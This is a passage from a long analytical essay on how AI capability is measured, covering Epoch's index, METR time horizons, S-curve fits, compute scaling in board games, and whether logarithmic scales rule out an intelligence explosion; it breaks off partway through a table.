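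High scores on the index also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top places. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

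## Are AI time horizons evidence of exponential progress?

A point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. METR, a research nonprofit, instead expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It estimates how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing, and calls this the model's time horizon. METR's horizons have grown exponentially, while Epoch's index has risen linearly apart from its bend in 2024. The two organisations test many of the same models, so much of the difference must come from the scales.

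### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, as they attempt a suite of tasks. The January 2026 suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

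AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, α is the slope and σ is the logistic curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. Its odds of completing a task are then two hours divided by the task's length, which gives 4:1 (80%) for a half-hour task and 1:4 (20%) for an eight-hour task.

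This is the Bradley–Terry model again. With a slope of 1, the horizon is the model's strength, human time is the task's strength, and the logarithm of the horizon is an Elo-style rating. With any other slope α, the odds of success are the ratio of the horizon to human time, raised to the power α. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.5. At that slope, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds on any task by about 1.4, or adds about 60 Elo points. The slope is a rough estimate because METR corrected a fitting error the following month.

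A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

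### How fast have horizons grown?

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
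|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

That release also enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. On the enlarged suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

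METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold a year. The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

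The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

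The measured pace of growth could also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because its times for those tasks would be too short. A task that would take the usual contractor 16 hours might be recorded as taking eight, and growth at the top of the scale would then be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

### From score to horizon

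A model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of a simpler number, the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a suite's tasks run from two seconds to 30 hours and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many take one to two hours as take four to eight. That range spans nearly 16 doublings, and each contains about 6% of the tasks.

When a model's horizon doubles, its success curve moves one doubling towards the longer tasks. Away from the ends of the suite, the model therefore completes about 6% more of the tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical, the shorter tasks it fails balance the longer ones it completes. If the shortest task has length a and the longest has length b, then

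h = a × (b/a)^score

For this suite, the formula gives the following horizons.

| Share of tasks completed | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 seconds |
| 40% | 2.6 minutes |
| 60% | 23 minutes |
| 80% | 3.4 hours |

Each extra 20 percentage points in score multiplies the time horizon by about nine. A model series that gains 1.5 points a month therefore doubles its horizon every four months. The same results form a straight line when plotted as scores and an exponential curve when plotted as horizons.

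METR's tasks are spread a little less evenly, but Lewis found a similar ratio in its data, about 6 points of score for each doubling. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reports that accuracy on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, is alone enough to predict the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

This doesn't make the exponential growth an illusion. METR fits each horizon without using the model's release date, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to grow at a constant rate. If scores had stalled in 2024, horizons would have stalled too. A horizon also depends less on the choice of tasks than a score does. If METR doubled the number of very short tasks, every capable model's score would go up, but its horizon would hardly change as long as the fitted curve had the right shape.

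Lewis gives an example in which the fitted curve clearly has the wrong shape. If we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, because the extra successes make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis suspects this happens because METR combines very short tasks with longer ones, which have many steps and so separate models more sharply. As models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, their horizons could have started growing faster even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

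### The case for hours

Unlike an ECI score, time has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Hours also connect a test result to something outside the test, as heat engines did for temperature, because employers pay for labour by the hour. At $80 an hour, a freelancer charges $400 for a five-hour task and $960 for a 12-hour task, so delegating the longer task to a machine saves more than twice as much each time the machine succeeds.

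But hours measure the length of tasks, and a model's ability need not be proportional to the length of the tasks it can do. Two people who work for four hours each supply eight hours of labour, but two models with four-hour horizons don't make one model with an eight-hour horizon. Similarly, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task. A firm whose work consists entirely of one-hour tasks would benefit from a model with a longer horizon only if that model did those tasks more reliably.

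The number of hours also depends on whom METR times. On tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the contractors, who had never seen the code. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. If METR had timed experienced insiders instead and they were always ten times as fast, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

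Time horizons for work inside AI companies may differ from those on METR's tasks by more than a constant factor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, horizons for ordinary research work have a different doubling time from horizons on METR's tasks, and multiplying by a constant won't convert one into the other.

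### How human time grows with difficulty

Lewis argues that the exponential growth in AI time horizons comes from how long people take on tasks rather than from AI. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions find that the times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. In a common model, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the question minus the person's ability.

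Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time a task takes people, so that tasks at levels 1 to 5 take a programmer 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. An AI model that advances by one level every year then doubles its time horizon every year. Its ability rises by equal steps, and its horizon grows exponentially only because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

The lognormal shape only weakly supports this view, for the same reason that a bell curve doesn't give IQ real units. The same times also fit a rule that divides difficulty by ability, just as game results fit ExpElo as well as Elo. Under that rule, the level 5 task is 16 times as difficult as the level 1 task, and the better programmer is twice as able as the other.

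A better reason to use the logarithm is that the ratio of times between two levels is the same for both programmers, while the difference isn't. Going from level 4 to level 5 doubles each programmer's time, but adds eight hours for one and four for the other. If we want a step in difficulty to have the same size whoever attempts the task, we should measure it by the ratio.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether those steps are also equal for AI models, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could only stay level or rise. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for the models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes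 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flexible curve also better predicted results on groups of tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting. It changed the horizon estimates most for models from around GPT-4's time with horizons of two to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. It changed the estimates for the strongest models only a little.

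They also estimated each model's ability on a Rasch scale, which doesn't use hours as its unit. Once they had chosen the scale's zero and unit, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's logarithmic chart is therefore very nearly a chart of Elo-style ratings. Exponential growth in horizons and roughly linear growth in ratings are both correct descriptions of the same test results. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the match must hold for much longer tasks, where the curve could become flat or steep again.

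### One version step

In METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719. The newer model added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis thinks this is an odd description of a version update, but that anyone who treats capability as proportional to the horizon has to accept it.

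Some of the oddity comes from noise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At the low end, the gain over Opus 4.5 would be only about 25 minutes, while the 131-day doubling time implies a gain of around 145 minutes in the two and a half months between the two models. But better measurements wouldn't remove the oddity, because anything that doubles at a constant rate gains as much in each doubling period as in all the time before it. The same comparison would soon arise with another pair of models.

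A savings account that grows from $293 to $719 also gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history, and dollars are still a good measure of money. So a gain larger than all earlier gains combined is no objection to hours as a measure of how long a task a model can complete. Such a gain counts against hours only as a measure of general capability, and only if we have independent reason to think that the step to Opus 4.6 was smaller than all the progress before it.

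Measuring from GPT-4, with its horizon of about 3.5 minutes, shows how much depends on the scale.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 290 | 426 | 1.5 |
| Doublings | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

On the logarithmic scale, the version step is a fifth of the progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. In METR's tests, it corresponds to about 8 more tasks in every hundred. Most people who have used all three models would probably find a fifth closer to their experience, although the disagreement over GPT-5 showed that impressions are a poor guide to exact ratios.

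Hours also stop working as a unit when the people being timed can't do the task. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. Most would probably never have managed it, so the task has no length on this scale. Even a model with a horizon of many years might be unable to do it.

### Does a plateau fit as well?

The Wharton forecast of a plateau came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* In February, they argued that METR's data fitted a levelling-off about as well as an exponential. They took the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025 and fitted an S-curve to their horizons in minutes:

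h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling and the two δs set the timing. The best-fitting curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth had already begun to slow. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when it is steepest, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes, so the fitted ceiling is a little over three hours.

Their second model gives a reason for a plateau. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training that began with o1:

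h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base curve was steepest in November 2024, and the model's estimate for the steepest point of the reasoning curve was June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-curves with staggered timing can look exponential for a long time, because each new technology starts to grow quickly as the previous one levels off. The product stops growing when the last S-curve levels off.

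The simple S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But this comparison depends on measuring the errors in minutes. An error of 20% is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, and about one minute for GPT-4, whose horizon was then 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the newer model's error counts roughly a thousand times as much. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the two errors count equally.

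The data were also too noisy to separate the curves. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so the difference between an error of 5 minutes and one of 18 means little. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and that comparing errors in minutes is unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast to rely on.

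METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good objection to any particular estimate, but it also means that a good exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling further ahead.

Later models ruled out the simple S-curve. Opus 4.5, which METR had measured in December 2025 but which wasn't among the 15, already had a time horizon of nearly five hours, above the curve's ceiling, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. The two-part model allowed growth to continue for longer, and its forecast roughly matched METR's trend until July 2026. But that trend, which doubled every seven months, would have reached only about six hours by then, so both forecasts were too low, and far below the working-week tasks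 of November.

The idea behind the two-part model could still be right. If the exponential growth comes from several separate advances, it will last only as long as new ones keep arriving, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show when the advances will stop.

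## Does the cost in computing power make a logarithmic scale natural?

METR's horizons tie a model's ability to human working time. Computing power is another outside measure with real units, since a computer's operations can be counted and cost money. In chess, computing power grew exponentially for decades while ratings rose in a nearly straight line. Some people conclude that ability naturally follows the logarithm of computing power, which would make an Elo-style scale the right one. Some also think this makes an intelligence explosion unlikely.

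### How many points does a doubling buy?

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead. If there are ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Good programs skip most of these positions, but each extra turn still multiplies the work. If each extra turn also adds about the same number of rating points, then each equal step in rating requires multiplying the computing power by about the same factor.

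*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. In Go, it went with 246 more points. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase.

These are correlations, and programmers were finding better methods during the same decades, so some of the 242 points may come from those methods. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. But they also mention a study that found a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. This suggests that software mattered more than the remaining 12% implies.

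Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the computing power. Stockfish's developers measured how much the same program gains from running faster. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) takes a formula from their results that implies a gain of 99 points for each doubling of computing power.

Other experiments varied the computing power used for training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero did. With very little training, they played at random. After that, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, until the networks played perfectly. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a rise of 220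 points per tenfold increase for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. The rate stayed constant almost up to perfect play.

| Game | Rating points per tenfold increase | Rating points per doubling | Effect of a doubling on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 73 | × 1.5 |
| Go programs | 246 | 74 | × 1.5 |
| Stockfish at different speeds | 329 | 99 | × 1.8 |
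| Hex | 500 | 151 | × 2.4 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 66 | × 1.5 |

Neumann and Gros don't know why the slope for Hex is more than twice as steep as theirs. It may be the game, or it may be that Jones made his larger networks deeper as well as wider. Either way, how much a doubling of computing power raises the rating depends on the game and the type of program. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a straight line still lets a developer calculate in advance how much computing power a target rating will need.

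### Two descriptions of the same law

Neumann and Gros noticed that researchers had sometimes overlooked power laws in games because they plotted Elo ratings. Suppose a rating rises by *c* points for every tenfold increase in computing power C. Since 400 rating points multiply strength by ten,

strength is proportional to C^(c/400)

Saying that a rating rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power is equivalent to saying that strength grows as a power of computing power. For chess programs, that power, c/400, is about 0.6.

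In his CITP post, Felten used his chart to argue that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes lead to "less-than-exponential improvement in AI performance". In the data of Thompson and colleagues, computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings by 37.6 points a year. That rating gain equals 24% annual growth in strength, so on the strength scale the improvement was also exponential, though slower than the growth in computing power.

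Even the lower rate depends on what counts as one contest. If a contest is a match won by the first player to lead by two games, the odds of winning it are the square of the odds of winning a single game. Measured that way, strength grew by 54% a year, faster than computing power.

Jones suggests a simple model that might explain the effect of computing power in Hex. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Networks with twice their opponent's computing power won roughly that often in Hex, although the fitted slope implies 70%. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

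The formula for this toy game is the Bradley–Terry model with the number of draws as a player's strength, so strength is exactly computing power. Ratings still rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, by 120 points per doubling, but only because a rating is the logarithm of strength. The straight line therefore can't show that the logarithm is the more natural scale, and the number of draws describes these players at least as well.

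Weather forecasts are a better test, because their errors are measured in degrees, without a logarithm. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. In protein folding, the same increase improved predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. Slow returns to computing power are therefore not just a product of Elo's formula. But each tenfold increase can't keep adding the same improvement indefinitely, since a forecast's error can't fall below zero. For the oil company BP, a tenfold increase went with a 43-point rise in the percentage of successful wells. At that rate, three tenfold increases would take a company from no successes to more than 100%.

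### Do benchmark curves favour the logarithm?

A commentator argued in 2026 that AI benchmark scores also support using a logarithmic scale. The argument uses effective compute, training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with half the operations, its effective compute has doubled.

Suppose the best models' score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 50% as effective compute grows from 1 unit to 3.2, and from 50% to 90% as it grows from 3.2 to 10. On a logarithmic axis, the two halves of the rise are equally wide and the curve is a symmetrical S. On an ordinary axis, the first half spans 2.2 units and the second 6.8. On a harder benchmark, the same rise in score might happen as compute grows from 10 units to 100. That rise would be ten times as wide as the first on an ordinary axis, but the same width on a logarithmic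 one.

According to the commentator, scores on most benchmarks rise from 10% to 90% when computing power increases by a factor of between about 3 and 100. The curves of score against computing power are symmetrical and similar in width only on a logarithmic axis, which is a reason to prefer that axis as a measure of intelligence.

One reader objected that these curves result from how tests are designed, because designers avoid tests that models have already mastered and mix easy and hard questions so that a test stays useful for longer. Scores would then follow much the same S-curves no matter how fast AI was improving. The commentator replied that the logarithm still gives the shortest description of the curves.

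This doesn't answer the objection. The commentator puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. If designers aim for tests that last about a year, their tests will typically span a tenfold increase, and the equal widths will come from the designers' aims. Nor is the logarithmic description really shorter. The same curve is

score = C^k / (C^k + D^k)

where C is the model's effective compute, D is the amount needed to score 50%, and k sets the steepness. This formula has no logarithm in it, and it has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. The symmetry isn't firmly established either, since a clipped straight line fitted Epoch's benchmark data as well as the logistic curve did.

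Using effective compute also makes the argument partly circular. Researchers can't measure improvements in algorithms by counting operations, so they infer them from how much less computation a new model needs to match an older model's score. Test scores therefore help determine both axes. A stronger test would be to train models with the same method but different amounts of computation, and plot their success on individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

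### Fifty IQ points for every tenfold increase?

The commentator then estimated how effective compute converts to IQ. People's chance of correctly answering a typical IQ question rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. On a typical AI benchmark, the same rise takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If the two rises are equivalent, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points, and going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 such increases. The commentator concluded that an IQ in the thousands might be physically impossible to reach in our solar system.

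The estimate compares single questions with whole benchmarks. A benchmark contains questions of different difficulty, so its score rises over a wider range of computing power than the chance of answering any one of them. If a typical question needed only a 3.2-fold increase in computing power, a tenfold increase would add 100 points instead of 50. The commentator allowed for anything from 25 to 100. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which tests models on IQ questions that were probably not in their training data, measured gains of 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. The commentator took this as a lower bound, because some questions on a human test are much harder for models than for people and others are much easier.

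An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning on an ordinary IQ scale, because it is 60 standard deviations above average and no sample of people could show what such a score would look like.

The commentator later withdrew part of the argument, calling the analogy with IQ unjustified because most IQ scales are based on a bell curve or, in older tests, on ratios. The commentator also estimated that one unit on a Rasch-type scale equals roughly 7 to 15 IQ points. Raising the chance of answering a question correctly from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 of these units, or between 31 and 66 IQ points, so the original figure of 50 could still be roughly right as a conversion. But a Rasch scale is logarithmic by construction, so its fit with a logarithmic axis is not evidence about intelligence.

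The commentator still preferred the logarithm for AI, because effective compute had grown perhaps 100,000-fold in five years while AI seemed to improve quickly but steadily. That would be strange if intelligence were proportional to effective compute. But this argument relies on an impression of steadiness, which someone who follows benchmark scores would form whatever the right scale was. Someone who paid for AI by the length of the tasks it completes would have seen growth that was far from steady.

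### Epoch's index and training compute

Ho and colleagues plotted the capability scores behind Epoch's index against training computation and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. They modelled it as

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the value of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family were built with the same methods, so differences between them should come mainly from computation.

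On average, k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in computation adds 0.39 units, or about 9 points on the public index. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Each family had only four models, too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve. The Llama 2 models gained about 11 index points per tenfold increase in computation, and the later Llama 3.1 models gained about 7.

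The same fit gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, as much as a sixfold increase in computation would add. The estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because k is uncertain. If a model family gains less from extra computation, more of the overall progress has to come from algorithms. The Llama 2 estimate of k implies a fourfold gain in efficiency a year, and the Llama 3.1 estimate a twentyfold gain.

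Anthropic's recent disclosures also suggest that algorithms have mattered a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable models available. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said computation is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than outsiders had expected.

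If better methods produce much of the progress, a scale based on raw computation can't measure ability, and one based on effective compute has to convert better methods into an equivalent amount of computation. The conversion rate seems to depend on model size. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for much larger models is sixfold a year.

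Part of the gap could come from the different tests and years, but some methods also help large models much more than small ones. If a new method is worth 10% more computation to a small model and four times the computation to a large one, it has no single value in effective compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could change k as well as b, in which case the lines for old and new methods would have different slopes.

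Kaplan's article mainly uses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss tends to fall as a power of computation. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation removes 10% of the avoidable loss, the part that better training could still remove. Three increases would take that loss from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, with each improvement smaller than the one before. The same three increases would add equal steps to Epoch's index. Whether returns to computing power are constant or diminishing therefore depends on how we measure ability. Loss and ability also don't always move together, since Neumann and Gros found that a network's loss on test positions was a poor guide to its playing strength.

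### Does a logarithm rule out an intelligence explosion?

If each equal step in intelligence requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, even exponential growth in effective compute produces only steady progress. The 2026 commentator inferred from this that an intelligence explosion would be hard to produce. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace, partly because performance improves so slowly as hardware gets better.

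This reasoning covers how computing power turns into ability. An explosion also depends on how ability affects the speed of research, which the logarithm leaves open. Let R be the rating of the AI systems that do the research, measured from where they start, and suppose it changes according to

dR/dt = c × e^(aR)

Here *c* is the initial pace and *a* is the effect of greater ability on the pace. Better AI systems do research faster, but they also use up the easiest improvements. The sign of *a* depends on which effect is larger.

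If *a* is zero, the two effects cancel. The rating rises in a straight line, and strength grows exponentially. If *a* is above zero, the solution is

R = −(1/a) × ln(1 − act)

which goes to infinity at time 1/(ac). The next table starts each case at 50 rating points a year. In the first, the pace doubles with every 400 points gained, so *a* is about 0.0017. In the last, it halves.

| Rating gained | Strength | Pace doubles every 400 points | Pace stays the same | Pace halves every 400 points |
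|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 5.8 years | 8 years | 11.5 years |
| 800 | 100 | 8.7 years | 16 years | 34.6 years |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 10.1 years | 24 years | 80.8 years |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 10.8 years | 32 years | 173 years |

In the first case, each step takes half as long as the one before, and the rating and strength both become infinite after 11.5 years. Taking a logarithm can't remove that date, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. An expected score against a fixed opponent would instead reach 100% on that date.

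Nothing real has an infinite rating, so some limit would end this growth first, as perfect play limits ratings in chess. Until then, the equation predicts that each step will take half as long as the last, and people would notice that acceleration whatever scale they used.

The last column shows how a chart of strength can mislead. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before, yet strength rises by an average of less than one unit a year during the first increase and about 19 a year during the third. A chart of strength would curve upwards throughout, even though the AI systems took longer and longer to reach each new level.

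A logarithmic law therefore doesn't by itself make an explosion unlikely. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of rating points, and the first increase takes a year. If each step shortens the next by 20%, the steps take 1, 0.8, 0.64 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into five years. If each step instead lengthens the next by 20%, progress gradually stalls under the same logarithmic law.

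Felten's chart contains almost no evidence about this, because chess programs don't design their successors. Better play did produce better training games for Jones's networks, and their ratings still followed the logarithm of computing power. But those networks couldn't improve their own learning method or design faster chips.

In 2010 David Chalmers, another philosopher, wrote that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs something like a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail if, for example, a 10% increase in one generation led to only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the increases kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began.

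These percentages have no fixed meaning on a rating scale, but on the strength scale a 10% gain is worth about 17 rating points. If every generation of AI gained 10% in strength and took a year to design the next, the rating would rise in a straight line. If each generation also took 10% less time than the one before, all the generations, however many there were, would fit into ten years. The two cases differ only in how long each generation takes, and that time is the same on every scale.

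Thorstad's better argument against an intelligence explosion is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. This argument is about the effort needed to make the next improvement, so it doesn't depend on the scale we use to measure improvements. If ideas become harder to find, *a* is smaller, but whether *a* becomes negative is an empirical question.

### Measuring the feedback

Economists and AI forecasters usually put the question in terms of a number called r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

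r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Efficiency here means how much less computation a new method needs to match an old model. The old and new models have the same ability, so switching from Elo to ExpElo, or to any other order-preserving scale, does not change r.

In a simple version of the theory, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.4 times as much research as the last. The same computers can run twice as many AI researchers after each doubling, so the next one takes only about 0.7 times as long, and progress explodes. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. The dividing line is r = 1. If rating points rise with the logarithm of efficiency, an r above 1 corresponds to an *a*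 above zero.

Methods that work best in large models can distort estimates of efficiency gains. Companies have been making their training runs larger while improving their algorithms, so part of the measured efficiency gain may come from the larger runs. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would hardly grow. Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods with last year's 10²⁵ operations, the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5-fold.

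Davidson considers the distortion small, but in this example correcting for it lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter. The same correction would reduce an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion to progress that slows down. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would show how large the correction is.

AI systems have clearly begun to speed up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reviewed METR's investigation of Anthropic. The company seemed to her to have already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly responsible for the difference.

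That comparison does depend on the scale, because the two rates are for models at different levels of ability. Asking how long the same improvement would have taken without AI's help avoids the problem, because it compares the times needed to reach the same level.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. If AI assistance doubles the pace once and further gains in ability don't increase it further, *c* is larger, *a* is still zero, and the rating follows a steeper straight line. To estimate *a*, researchers need to measure the pace over several successive gains in ability. One of the upward-bending curves that Epoch AI couldn't tell apart was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a finite date.

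## When is steady progress on a rating reassuring, and when is it alarming?

An intelligence explosion would require AI progress to keep getting faster. But even when an AI rating rises at a constant pace, people's lives can change suddenly, gradually or hardly at all, depending on how a lead in rating affects outcomes.

### One line, three outcomes

Suppose an AI system starts level with human experts and pulls ahead of them by 100 Elo-style points a year. If the two sides compete, only winning counts. In other work, the value of the system's output might be proportional to its strength. And for some jobs, the system is useless until it leads by, say, 350 points and fully capable after that.

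| Year | Lead | Chance of winning a contest | Value proportional to strength | Value with a threshold at 350 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 64% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 85% | 5.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 10.0 | 1 |

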